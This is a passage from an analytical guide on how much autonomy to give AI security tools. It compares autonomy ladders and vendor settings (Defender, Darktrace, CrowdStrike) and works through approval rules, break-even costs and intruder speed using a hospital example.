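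Suppose the task is isolating a scanner console, which is simple (C = 0.2) but carries the highest risk (R = 1). Both weights are 0.5, so the first bracket comes to 0.6. If trust is 0.2, autonomy is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the isolation waits for approval. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy becomes 0.94, and the AI may isolate the console with nobody watching, even though the console is just as important as before. With complete trust, the formula gives full autonomy to any action, however dangerous.

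A hospital that always wants a person to approve certain actions therefore needs a separate rule for them. The ranges also have gaps, so a result of 0.65 has no level. The formula is best used to see which way each factor should push the decision, not to calculate a setting.

Zeltser's five levels run from L0 to L4:

- L0, Manual: a person does all the work.
- L1, Advisory: the AI recommends and drafts, and a person performs every action.
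- L2, Supervised: the AI performs the action after a person approves it.
- L3, Conditional: the AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- L4, Independent: the AI acts by itself, and a person audits afterwards.

Zeltser considers the step from L2 to L3 the biggest increase in authority, because L3 is the first level at which the AI acts without approval for each action.

*Trust, Then Autonomy* (bfilar, 2026) describes the third ladder, which comes from the email-security vendor Sublime Security and starts at 1. At Level 1 (Assisted), the AI presents information. At Level 2 (Guided), it recommends actions, which need approval. At Level 3 (Supervised), it acts within defined boundaries and people review its work later. At Level 4 (Conditional), it acts by itself in well-tested situations, with oversight only at the boundary. At Level 5 (Full autonomy), it acts autonomously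 in all well-understood situations.

bfilar argues that customers grant autonomy on the strength of evidence and that vendors can't sell it. He also holds that no level is wrong in itself, and that a well-designed Level 2 system beats a poorly designed Level 4. This is a useful corrective to sales material that treats the top of the ladder as the goal, though a company whose own agents can move up the ladder also has a reason to describe it as a path.

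### What happens if nobody responds?

The ladders are easier to compare if we ask what happens at each level when the AI finds something at two in the morning and no person reacts.

| If nobody responds | Sheridan and Verplank | Mohsin and colleagues | Zeltser | Sublime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the AI has no part in the work | 1 | 0 | L0 | None |
| Information or advice goes unread | 2 to 4 | 1 | L1 | 1 |
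| The proposed action waits and does not run | 5 | 2, for critical actions | L2 | 2 |
| The action runs once the time to refuse is up | 6 | None | None | None |
| The action runs if it is within set limits | None | 2, for other actions; 3 | L3 | 3 and 4 |
| The action runs | 7 to 10 | 4 | L4 | 5 |

Placing some levels requires judgment, especially when an autonomy scale describes supervision but not what the AI does when the supervisor is absent. Even so, several pitfalls are clear.

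"Supervised" is the most confusing term. A supervised AI waits for approval on Zeltser's ladder, but on Sublime's it acts first and people review its work later. A hospital whose policy permits "supervised autonomy" could therefore buy a product that complies with the policy's wording but takes a computer offline overnight without anyone approving it. "Conditional" is the name of L3 on Zeltser's ladder and Level 4 on Sublime's. At level 4, the AI acts alone on Zeltser's ladder but still has a boundary on Sublime's.

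Zeltser, Sublime, and Mohsin and colleagues all associate Level 2 with approval, but they don't all require it for the same actions. In Mohsin and colleagues' example, the software starts isolating computers when it detects malware and waits for confirmation only before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts, so an ordinary laptop apparently goes offline without anyone's approval. At Levels 2 and 3, their AI also dismisses alerts it classifies as false alarms. Zeltser's L2 would require approval for each of these actions.

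Terms such as "human-in-the-loop" are not enough to establish a product's level of autonomy. Mohsin and colleagues put "Human-in-the-Loop" in the heading of their Level 3, but describe analysts who supervise "human-on-the-loop" while the AI acts. A buyer who relied on the heading would expect to approve each action.

Sublime's top two levels are also hard to tell apart. Sublime Security claims that they differ only in trust, but its guide lists detecting errors and rolling them back as the human control at Level 4, and "n/a" at Level 5. Losing the ability to catch and reverse mistakes would be a large practical difference, even if people trusted the system.

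None of the three security ladders includes the sixth level of the 1978 scale, where silence counts as consent. Some products work this way. For example, Sophos customers can tick a box that lets Sophos act if nobody answers the phone. On a form with only Zeltser's levels, an administrator might record that arrangement as L2 because Sophos asks first, or as L3 because Sophos may act without an answer. L3 is closer to what happens at night, when calls are more likely to go unanswered.

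### Defender's five levels

Products have their own lists, and few match any ladder. Microsoft's five levels for automated investigation in Defender for Endpoint depend mainly on where on the computer a malicious file sits. Microsoft names them Full, three kinds of Semi, and No automated response. The following table shows what happens to a malicious file at each level:

| Level | File in a temporary folder | File in an ordinary program folder | File in a Windows system folder |
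|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Semi, approval for core folders | Removed | Removed | Waits |
| Semi, approval for non-temp folders | Removed | Waits | Waits |
| Semi, approval for all folders | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| No automated response | No investigation | No investigation | No investigation |

Downloads count as temporary in Microsoft's later wording of the third level. This makes sense because the computer seldom needs a freshly downloaded file to run, whereas removing the wrong system file can stop Windows from starting. A file's folder is a rough guide to the damage that a wrong removal could do, but it doesn't show how important a program is. The software that drives the hospital's scanner probably sits in an ordinary program folder, and at the second level in the table, Defender could remove a file from that folder without asking.

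"Semi-automated" describes three of the five levels, so an administrator who reports only that word hasn't said which removals need approval. One of the three levels requires approval for every removal, while another requires it only for removals from system folders.

Even the highest level of automation, "full", has had an exception. According to Microsoft, an investigation that found the same malicious item on other computers automatically expanded to include them, but expanding to ten or more devices needed approval. This limit is sensible because an error repeated on ten machines is worse than an error on one, but it also means that part of the response to a fast-spreading attack could be left waiting for approval.

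Customers should check whether these rules still apply. Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), the notice of the September 2026 change that ended separate investigations, does not explain what happens to the five levels. Everywan found all five still in Microsoft's documentation on 31 August, the day before the change was due to begin. Customers whose policy documents name a Defender level should confirm in the live console that the level exists and find out what it now controls.

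### Actions that the label does not cover

Attack disruption, which contains devices and accounts during an attack, is a separate Microsoft Defender feature and is on by default. It can run without manual approval on semi-automated device groups, regardless of whether the group's automation level requires approval to remove files.

Suppose the hospital's administrator sets the scanner consoles to "Semi, approval for all folders", wanting no scanner to go offline without a phone call. This level makes file removals wait for approval, but attack disruption can still contain a console if it identifies an attack involving that machine. Microsoft (2026) reports that the feature stops ransomware attacks in an average of 30 seconds, so the on-call technician would learn of the containment only afterward.

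The administrator could choose "No automated response", which excludes the group from automated containment. But that level also ends automated investigation on those machines, and Microsoft advises using it for only a few devices. The administrator could be more precise by keeping the semi-automated level and excluding the consoles from attack disruption individually. Microsoft allows exclusions for devices, user accounts and IP addresses, though it warns that each one weakens protection. With either choice, an excluded console could spread ransomware while the hospital looks for someone to approve its isolation.

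Even "No automated response" stops only automated investigations and the actions that follow from them. Other protections, including antivirus, can still be active on the same computer.

Vulnerability shielding, a newer Defender feature that Microsoft announced in preview for its November 2026 Ignite conference, has different levels of autonomy before and during an attack. It restricts access to a computer with a known weakness until someone installs the permanent fix. Before an attack, an agent draws up a plan and tests it against 90 days of recorded activity, and Microsoft promises that "nothing is implemented without your approval". During an attack, attack disruption applies the same kind of restriction autonomously.

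On Zeltser's ladder, shielding is therefore normally at L2 and moves to L3 or L4 when the software concludes that an attack is in progress. A buyer told only about the promise of approval would not know about this increase in autonomy. Customers can exclude devices and applications, undo a restriction with one click or turn shielding off, but they need to know about the increase first.

### Modes, bounds and proposed fixes

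Darktrace, a British security company, offers a simpler choice. Its *Autonomous Response* can run in Human Confirmation mode or fully autonomously. It can take actions ranging from blocking one type of connection to cutting a device off entirely. One intermediate action limits a device to traffic that Darktrace classifies as normal for it or for similar devices.

Customers can also restrict the response to certain times, devices or events. The hospital could allow autonomous action only on office laptops at night. A single mode would then describe the whole product poorly, because what happens when nobody responds would depend on the device and the time.

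Darktrace reports that 85 per cent of its customers deploy detection and "autonomous response" together. Autonomous Response is a product name and covers a mode that waits for confirmation, so the figure doesn't show how many customers let the product act alone. Darktrace also says that many organisations start with confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks, but it gives no number.

CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint protection, uses the phrase "bounded autonomy" for its Charlotte AI, meaning that the customer sets the limits within which the AI may decide and act. Charlotte AI therefore belongs in the table's row for actions within set limits, but the phrase doesn't specify how wide those limits are. It could describe an AI that may close only the most obvious false alarms or one that may isolate any computer in the building.

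A useful bound is specific. Zeltser gives the example of an agent that may isolate up to five workstations when a high-confidence detection fires, but needs approval from the person leading the incident response to isolate a server or a sixth workstation. An administrator can set such a limit in a product, and an auditor can check it. Anyone offered "bounded autonomy" should ask which actions the agent may take without approval, on which machines, on how many and at what level of confidence.

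Tools that propose code fixes are at the cautious end. GitHub's Copilot Autofix suggests a change when a scanner finds a security flaw, and a developer can accept, edit or dismiss it. This could be Zeltser's L1, because a person makes the change, or L2, because the AI writes it and the person only has to approve it. Either way, the flaw stays in the code until a developer acts.

### Which levels customers say they use

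Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is the most detailed survey of these levels. It asked respondents for the "level of AI autonomy in your SOC today":

| Answer | All respondents | CISOs | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: AI can act independently, including some remediation actions | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| Medium: AI can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| Low: AI only recommends | 13% | 5% | 27% |
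| None: AI has no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 4% |

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive in charge of security. Darktrace ran the survey online with the research firm AimPoint Group in October and November 2025, and 1,540 people in 14 countries responded. Most held leadership positions, and only 8 per cent were operators, analysts or incident responders, the people most likely to see what the AI does day to day.

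Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how advanced their organisations are and that practitioners are more realistic. That is plausible, but the two groups may work for different kinds of organisation. If the threat analysts in the table are that same 8 per cent, there were about 120 of them, and about 11 (9 per cent) answered "high". The survey would have been much more informative if an executive and an analyst from each organisation had answered the question.

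A larger difficulty is that the wording made respondents give one level for a whole SOC, which is almost impossible because the level can differ among the four kinds of work described in 2000. A hospital's antivirus might delete malware by itself while its AI closes most alerts and its analysts approve every isolation. The hospital would naturally answer "medium" because a person approves the dramatic actions, but the correct answer is "high" because the software takes some remediation actions independently.

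Probably more than 14 per cent of respondents use software that acts without approval. Full automation has been the default for new Defender customers since 2020, and attack disruption is also on by default. Some of the 70 per cent who answered "medium" presumably use such products. The survey is better evidence of how security staff think of their AI than of what the AI is allowed to do.

Darktrace also has an interest in the result, because it sells autonomous response. In the same survey, 74 per cent of respondents said they were limiting the AI's autonomy until its explanations improved, a finding that suits a company trying to win customers' trust. The numbers may still be accurate, but another source would help confirm them.

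The other surveys don't supply one. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) covers a report by Kai, in which 32 per cent of organisations allowed automated remediation without human approval. That is more than double Darktrace's figure, but Kai's report deals largely with finding and fixing vulnerabilities, where remediation may mean installing an update. Arctic Wolf, another security vendor, commissioned a survey of 1,350 decision-makers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2026) describes many organisations as reluctant to trust AI with autonomous security decisions. This finding concerns their attitudes rather than their product settings.

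The figures closest to independent come from a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, which Zeltser cites. It found that 41 per cent of organisations used generative AI for security work under strict policy, while 39 per cent used it informally with no policy. These figures concern policies rather than levels of autonomy, but they suggest that many organisations couldn't answer Darktrace's question from any written record.

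An independent count of the autonomy levels customers have chosen would be more useful than another opinion poll. Vendors could publish one, since their systems store those settings.

### Questions to put to the vendor

Among the questions that bfilar recommends to buyers, one asks where the product sits on the autonomy scale "and what happens at the boundary". The second half will usually get the more useful answer. A buyer can go further by taking the product's actions one at a time, including closing an alert, and asking:

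1. If nobody responds, what happens after a minute, after a night and after a week? Some actions wait, some run and some lapse, as Defender's unapproved removals do.
2. Which features ignore this level? Ask for a list of everything in the product that can change a computer, an account or a message, with the setting that controls each one. Attack disruption belongs on that list for Defender.
3. What are the limits, in numbers? "High-confidence threats only" is incomplete without the threshold and the greatest number of machines the AI may touch.
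4. What does the AI do when it reaches a limit? Sublime Security distinguishes a hard stop, which may wake somebody, from fallback instructions that let the agent carry on within its bounds. A hospital with nobody on call needs to know which it is buying.
5. Can the level change without an administrator? It may rise during an attack, as it does with vulnerability shielding, or at a set hour. An upgrade may also redefine it.
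6. Can the product enforce different levels for different actions? Zeltser warns that few of the products that agents connect to can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. If neither the product nor a manual check can enforce the level on paper, he advises lowering it to one that they can.

The answers should be in writing and name the product's settings, because a salesman and an engineer may use "autonomous" differently. Sublime Security observes that vendors often advertise autonomy but sell products that need a person at every step. The opposite mistake, where the product acts without the approval the customer expected to give, does more damage.

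A customer can also check the first answer directly by putting a spare computer in its own device group, choosing the level under discussion, setting off a harmless test detection and making sure no one responds to it. The test should run at least overnight, since a timed action won't happen during a ten-minute demonstration. A standard antivirus test file will probably trigger malware removal but not attack disruption, which looks for signs of a larger attack. For attack disruption, the vendor should provide a simulation or show the record of a real case at the same level.

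## Deciding which actions wait for human approval

Once the hospital knows what its product does when nobody responds, it has to decide which of those actions it will accept. Requiring approval protects the hospital from the AI's mistakes but delays its correct actions. The size of both effects depends on the action and the machine, so a blanket policy will be too slow for some cases or too dangerous for others.

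### Blast radius and time to undo

An action's blast radius is how much damage it could cause if it is wrong, from annoying one employee to closing a hospital. It is usually considered alongside a second test, whether somebody can undo the action. Zeltser makes the second test stricter by adding a time limit. In a short version of his guidance for SANS, he reserves approval for actions that people "cannot undo before the damage spreads".

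Isolating an accountant's laptop passes both tests. The accountant phones the help desk, someone reconnects the laptop, and the hospital loses perhaps 15 minutes of one person's work. Isolating the server that delivers laboratory results fails them, even though reconnecting it takes the same click. Wards immediately stop receiving results, doctors start phoning the laboratory, and the backlog lasts for hours after the server is reconnected.

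The time to undo an action includes the time to notice it, which a vendor's promise of one-click reversal doesn't cover. If the AI acts on a laptop, the owner notices within minutes. But if it disables an account that only the overnight backup uses, the hospital may not find out until it needs the backup.

The AI can also repeat an error. A faulty update could make it treat a common program as malicious and isolate 300 laptops in a few minutes. Each isolation has a small blast radius, but together they could close the outpatient clinics. Zeltser's limit of five workstations per incident guards against this by requiring a person to review the incident before a sixth goes offline.

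Making an action reversible is sometimes better than requiring approval for it. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. If the agent deletes emails permanently, a mistake may destroy a legitimate message. An administrator can restore a quarantined message, so an agent that quarantines emails instead can handle routine removals without approval.

### Zeltser's matrix

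Each row of Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix covers one workflow in which the AI's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. The first column names the workflow, and the other five each record a decision about it. His sample row for isolating computers, with invented values, looks like this:

| Column | What to record | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The job and the event that starts it | Endpoint isolation, started by a detection |
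| Autonomy by action class | A level for each kind of action | Reading at L4, isolating at L2 |
| Accountable person | Who answers for the AI's actions | SOC manager, with an on-call incident response lead after hours |
| Gate | Who approves, overrides or reverses an action | An analyst approves each isolation; the lead approves any server or more than five workstations |
| Residual risk and safeguard | The harm that remains and what limits it | A needed machine goes offline; each isolation pages the lead, and the help desk can release a wrong one in minutes |
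| Reevaluation trigger and expiration | What reopens the decision, and when the permission ends | Two false isolations in a quarter keep isolation at L2; an accurate quarter can justify L3 |

The second column needs a way to group actions. Zeltser uses five classes, which differ in what a mistake costs and whether anyone can reverse it:

- Read: the AI queries logs, tickets or mailboxes. A wrong read changes nothing, but it may expose sensitive data.
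- Write: the AI changes something that it can put back itself, such as a ticket or an account's status.
- Send: the AI communicates with someone outside the team. Nobody can unsend the message.
- Spend: the AI commits money, credits or computing quota, possibly all of it before anyone looks.
- Delete: the AI removes something that returns only from a saved copy or by rebuilding it.

Zeltser classifies an action as a write or a delete by listing every change it makes and asking whether the AI could reverse each one in the same system, using the authority it already has. The action is a write only if the AI could reverse every change; otherwise, it is a delete.

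Isolating a computer therefore counts as a write, because it changes only the computer's network connection, which the AI can restore directly. Quarantining a file counts as a delete, because the AI removes the file from its folder, and restoring it requires a saved copy that the endpoint product deletes after a set number of days. Stopping a running program also counts as a delete, because it erases the contents of the program's memory. If an intruder planted the program, that memory may be the only evidence of what it did.

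Zeltser treats quarantine as a delete because the saved copy is a safeguard, and safeguards fail. Someone may have misconfigured the quarantine, or the retention period may have passed. The classification will probably seem odd to people who run antivirus software, since they think of quarantine as the gentle alternative to deletion. The hospital classifies the action as a delete and records the quarantine in the safeguards column, so the row shows both. Zeltser's scheme permits the hospital's antivirus to remove known malware automatically, as it already does, but the row should state how many days the hospital has to recover a file.

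The classes don't rank actions by danger. Isolating the laboratory server is a write and quarantining a newly downloaded file is a delete, but wrongly isolating the server would do far more harm. The AI could reconnect it, but the wards would already have spent hours without results. The hospital still has to judge the blast radius for each group of machines.

An action that falls into several classes takes the lowest of their autonomy levels, so an action that disables an account and emails an outside supplier needs approval if either part does. If nobody can predict what a script will do, a person inspects and approves each run. An agent that reads text attackers may have written either stays at L2 or lower for every class of action where mistakes are serious or irreversible, or gets tighter limits, to reduce the damage from prompt injection.

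### The break-even rule

The tests sort the extreme cases, but a hospital also has machines in between, and the cost of delay may outweigh a large blast radius. A small calculation makes the trade-off explicit. It needs three values:

- p is the chance that a flagged alert is real.
- L is the extra loss from waiting for approval when the alert is real.
- C is the cost of a wrong action.

Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right and that review is free. Measured against a correct and immediate response, the costs are:

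| | Alert is real | Alert is false | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act automatically | 0 | C | (1 − p)C |
| Wait for approval | L | 0 | pL |

Automatic action is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the hospital should act automatically when

p > C / (C + L)

The hospital's AI flags 29 alerts a day, of which 9 are real, so p is 9/29, or about 31 per cent. The following table applies the rule to a workstation and a server, with invented costs:

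| | Workstation | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong isolation (C) | $200 | $100,000 |
| Extra loss from waiting (L) | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Average cost of acting automatically | $138 | $68,966 |
| Average cost of waiting | $1,552 | $6,207 |
| Break-even value of p | 3.8% | 83.3% |
| Cheaper choice | Automatic | Approval |

Automatic isolation is cheaper for workstations even though more than two-thirds of the isolations would be wrong. If all 29 alerts came from workstations, the 20 wrong isolations would cost $4,000 a day, while delays in the 9 real cases would cost $45,000. The hospital would do better to tolerate the mistakes and make them quick to reverse. Automatic isolation remains cheaper as long as at least about one in 26 flagged alerts is real, so the hospital's estimate of p could be badly off without changing the answer.

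For the server, mistaken automatic actions cost more than automatic action saves. With p at 9/29, automatic action becomes cheaper only when L exceeds 20/9 of C, or about $222,000, which is eleven times the table's figure for L.

An average L can be hard to picture because it combines many delays that cost nothing with a few that cost a great deal. Suppose an intruder who gets enough time causes $1 million of extra damage. An L of $20,000 then means that the delay gives the intruder enough time in one of every 50 real server threats. For L to reach $222,000, this would have to happen in more than one in five. A security team can debate these proportions much more usefully than a dollar figure.

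The rule averages over all flagged alerts, but some detections are right far more often than others, so p should come from tests of each kind of detection. It also treats each isolation as a separate event, which fails when one faulty update causes hundreds of them. Finally, it puts a price on harm to patients, but a hospital may reasonably refuse to let software disconnect a life-support machine, whatever the average cost. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, says in IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026) that some actions should be off-limits to an agent.

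### Paid reviewers, mistaken reviewers and empty nights

The hospital also pays for the time that review takes. If each review costs r, waiting costs r + pL. Adding r hardly changes the comparison for the server, but it can change the decision when the stakes are small. Suppose that wrongly quarantining an email costs $20 and leaving a malicious one in place during review costs $30. If review were free, waiting would be cheaper, at $9 against $14. If the review takes ten minutes of an analyst's time and costs $10, waiting rises to $19 and automatic quarantine is cheaper. It loses this advantage if someone checks every quarantined message afterwards, because the hospital then pays for the review either way.

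Reviewers also make mistakes, so the value of approval depends on how carefully they review. Suppose the server's reviewer refuses action on one real threat in ten, with a loss of $500,000 each time, and approves action on one false alarm in ten. Waiting then costs about $28,000 per flagged alert instead of $6,207, still well below the $68,966 for automatic action. But if the reviewer approves everything, waiting is always worse than automatic action, because the hospital suffers the same wrong actions plus the delay.

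L is higher at night, because the $20,000 figure for the server assumes that somebody answers reasonably soon. If an alert arrives at 2 a.m. and nobody reads it until 8 a.m., an intruder has six hours, and L might be $400,000. Waiting would then cost about $124,000 on average, compared with $68,966 for automatic isolation. For the same kind of alert, isolating this server would therefore require approval during the day but be automatic at night.

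C can also rise at night, because a wrong isolation at 2 a.m. may last until 8 a.m. if nobody is there to reverse it. If that doubles C to $200,000, automatic action costs about $138,000, and waiting is cheaper again. A hospital that allows automatic action at night because it has no staff to approve it should check that someone is available to undo it.

Paying someone to be on call may be better than either choice. If an on-call technician answers within half an hour and L falls to $40,000, waiting costs about $12,400 per alert, more than $56,000 less than the cheaper option at an unstaffed site with the original C. The hospital could also consider a narrower automatic action. With L at $20,000, automatic action on the server becomes worthwhile if C is below $9,000. Blocking the server's internet connections while it still delivers results to the wards might cost less than that, though the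 hospital should add the damage an intruder could still do inside the network.

### How fast intruders move

L depends on what an intruder can do between the alert and the approval. Security companies publish many figures for attackers' speed, but they cover different intervals and sets of attacks, and several describe exceptional cases.

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from first access to another machine, an interval it calls "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. A few slow cases usually raise an average like this, so more than half of the intrusions may have taken less than 29 minutes. The alert may also come after first access, which leaves less time for approval. A ten-minute approval would often arrive before the intruder moved to another machine, but one that took an hour usually would not.

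Stealing data takes longer than reaching a second machine. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) gives 72 minutes from first access to data theft "in the fastest attacks". KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that this figure describes the fastest 25 per cent of intrusions, so about three-quarters took longer. The equivalent figure a year earlier was 285 minutes. Palo Alto Networks drew on more than 750 major incidents between October 2024 and September 2025.

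Mandiant found a median of 22 seconds for handovers between groups of attackers, but such handovers appeared in only 9 per cent of its 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that the first group now often sets up the second group's malware or connection during the break-in.

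The handover figure still affects L for alerts that look minor. Kutscher advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as warnings of a more serious intrusion, and to deal with them before a human attacker starts working through the network. Prior compromise (access left by an earlier intrusion) was the starting point for 30 per cent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, double the share in 2024. A low-severity alert on an office workstation may therefore deserve a higher L than its label suggests.

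Other intruders are slow. In Mandiant's data, the median "dwell time", the period before the victim discovers an intrusion, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage cases it was 122 days. If an intruder has already been reading email for four months, waiting ten minutes for approval does very little additional harm.

Evidence about AI-run attacks is newer and more limited. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports an interview with Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of intelligence. He said that a group CrowdStrike calls VAULT PANDA used an AI agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. At that rate, the agent could run about 190 commands during a ten-minute wait for approval. Meyers also said that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 attackers using agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. He gave the interview at CrowdStrike's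 own conference, to a broadcaster that was a paid media partner of the event. The number of commands also does not show how much damage they did.

CrowdStrike's report on the first half of 2026 describes one incident in which a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes (CrowdStrike, 2026). The company doesn't attribute that speed to AI. SiliconANGLE notes that the report now includes automated attacks, while earlier editions included only those with a person at the keyboard. Differences from those editions may therefore reflect the new counting method as well as changes in attackers. Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

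| Interval | Time | Kind of figure | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to a second machine | 29 minutes | Average, 2025 | CrowdStrike |
| First access to a second machine | 27 seconds | Fastest case, 2025 | CrowdStrike |
| First access to data theft | 72 minutes | Fastest 25 per cent, October 2024 to September 2025 | Palo Alto Networks |
| Account takeover to data theft | Under 5 minutes | Single case, first half of 2026 | CrowdStrike |
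| 1,100 commands by an AI agent | 58 minutes | Single case, described in September 2026 | CrowdStrike, according to Nicole |
| First access to handover | 22 seconds | Median, 2025, where a handover occurred | Mandiant, according to Kutscher |
| Break-in to discovery | 14 days | Median, 2025 | Mandiant, according to Kutscher |

All three companies sell help with responding to attacks. Palo Alto Networks and Mandiant also learn mostly from incidents serious enough for the victim to call them in, which probably leaves out many attacks that ordinary defences stopped. Their figures are useful for estimating how quickly a serious intrusion could get worse, but not for estimating how many of the hospital's nine real alerts a day are serious, and L depends just as much on that number.

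*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article about defence in The Cipher Brief, cites a tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack, which fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. This is a strong reason to install updates faster. But the figures don't measure how far an intruder gets while an analyst decides whether to isolate a computer, so they shouldn't be used to decide which actions wait for approval.

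The hospital should time its approvals for a month, by day and by night, and compare the slow ones with the table. If a typical approval takes 40 minutes, that is longer than the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports.

### Machine speed against prior approval

People who want AI to act without approval argue mainly about L. The Cipher Brief's article says that as long as a person makes the decision, "the cycle runs at human speed", however quickly the AI gathers the evidence. In SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, Sean Malone, chief information security officer at the security vendor BeyondTrust, responds to the 72-minute figure by saying "you don't have time for handoffs, ticket queues". In *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire*, CrowdStrike promises to isolate an endpoint "before the adversary's automation can pivot to the next target".

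*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes an attack on a Darktrace customer that was running the company's response product in Human Confirmation mode. When a computer downloaded a suspicious program, the product recommended blocking the connection, but nobody approved the block. The computer then made more than 160,000 failed connections as it searched the network for other machines. After four days of inactivity, it planted a malicious file on 28 machines, and the attack ended with 40 devices encrypting files. Darktrace had recommended stronger action at each stage.

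Automatic blocking would very probably have stopped that attack early. But the attack lasted five days, so anyone who checked the approval queue daily would have had several chances to stop it. The case is therefore good evidence that leaving an approval queue unread is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that a prompt human decision is too slow. Darktrace also chose the example, and one successful attack can't show how often the product would have blocked something harmless.

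People who want prior approval give C more weight, as in Zeltser's rule about damage that spreads faster than anyone can undo it. In a November 2026 post, Darktrace similarly tells customers who connect outside AI assistants to its products to "retain human oversight of actions that could cause disruption". Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* describes delay as the weakness in today's defences, but warns that automation becomes "automated guesswork" if an organisation doesn't know its own machines. Without that knowledge, an AI can't tell the laboratory server from a spare one, so it can't estimate C.

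The least visible disagreement is about p, how often the AI is right. Slankamenac wants leaders to decide which processes can tolerate immediate action, "accepting that maybe one or two percent" of the actions will be wrong. He does not claim that any product achieves this rate. At the hospital, 69 per cent of the actions would be wrong. If p were 98 per cent, automatic isolation of the server would cost $2,000 per flagged alert and waiting would cost $19,600, so the earlier decision would reverse even with L and C unchanged. Two people who disagree about whether AI should isolate servers may therefore agree about attackers and downtime and differ only on how often the AI is right, which testing could settle.

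Slankamenac would still narrow the AI's authority for actions that are hard to reverse or that reach many systems, and he has a good reason beyond the averages. A hospital sees few real attacks on its servers, so it will take a long time to establish that p is 98 per cent and not 80, which is below the break-even point. An error in that estimate would do a lot of harm. Workstations produce many alerts and mistakes there do little harm, so the hospital can establish p for them quickly.

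The two camps disagree less about ordinary laptops. Slankamenac would let an agent isolate one with little or no approval, and The Cipher Brief's article and Zeltser's guidance both allow machine-speed action only for certain kinds of decision. But Zeltser's sample row starts every isolation at L2, which is too cautious for the hospital's office workstations under the break-even rule. The approvals give the SOC a record of how often the AI was right, but a hospital could collect much the same record by reviewing automatic isolations afterwards, if it can reverse them in minutes.

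### The hospital's approval list

With the costs above, the hospital could start from the following list. "Automatic" assumes that the detection has passed the hospital's tests.

| Action | Class | With someone available to approve | With nobody available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs about an alert | Read | Automatic | Automatic |
| Isolate up to five office workstations | Write | Automatic | Automatic |
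| Isolate a sixth | Write | Approval | Waits, and pages the on-call lead |
| Isolate the radiology workstation | Write | Approval | Automatic |
| Isolate the laboratory server | Write | Approval | Waits until the hospital arranges on-call cover or tests a narrower action |
| Quarantine known malware | Delete | Automatic if restoring works | Automatic if restoring works |
| Permanently delete email | Delete | Approval | Waits |
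| Email someone outside the hospital | Send | Approval | Waits |
| Buy more AI capacity | Spend | Approval | Waits |

The laboratory server is the least satisfactory entry. If six hours of delay really would cost $400,000 on average, the rule favours automatic isolation at night, but only when someone can quickly reverse a mistake, and nobody is available to do that for this server. The hospital shouldn't leave that gap for long.

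The radiology workstation gets different treatment from an office workstation because the emergency department may need it at any hour. Suppose a wrong isolation costs $3,000 and L is $5,000 for a short wait. The break-even p is then 37.5 per cent, slightly above the hospital's 31 per cent, so a technician should decide if one is available. If nobody will answer before morning and L rises to $50,000, waiting costs about $15,500 on average and automatic isolation about $2,100. Isolation would still cost less if a wrong one lasted long enough to double that figure.

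The alert at two in the morning was for a program reading stored passwords, which is a more specific warning than most. If tests showed that 60 per cent of such alerts were real, automatic isolation would cost $1,200 on average and waiting would cost $3,000. The hospital could then let the AI disconnect the workstation even when the technician is awake.

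## Testing the AI and deciding when to raise its level

The hospital's approval list marks some actions "automatic" on the assumption that the detection behind them has passed a test. Vendors' published accuracy figures can't replace that test, because an AI can have very high accuracy while missing a tenth of the real threats, or even all of them.

### What an accuracy figure measures

CrowdStrike's product page *Charlotte AI* advertises triage accuracy of more than 98 per cent. According to a footnote, this is the share of the AI's decisions that match those of the experts at Falcon Complete, CrowdStrike's own managed-detection service. When CrowdStrike (2025) announced the feature, it called the figure an "agreement rate", which is more exact.

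Agreement with experienced analysts is useful, but if they and the AI both close an alert about a real threat, the mistake counts as a success in the figure. The AI may also have learned the analysts' blind spots along with their skill, because CrowdStrike trained it on millions of triage decisions and developed it closely with Falcon Complete. Neither page gives the number of alerts in the test, the share that were real threats, or a separate figure for missed threats.

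CrowdStrike also claims that the feature saves customers more than 40 hours a week on average. It multiplied the average number of alerts by five minutes, its analysts' estimate of the time one alert takes. Forty hours is therefore 480 alerts a week, and disagreement on 2 per cent of them would be about 10 alerts. The 98 per cent figure doesn't show whether these are harmless alerts that the AI flagged, which would take the customer less than an hour, or attacks that the AI closed, which would be a serious problem every week.

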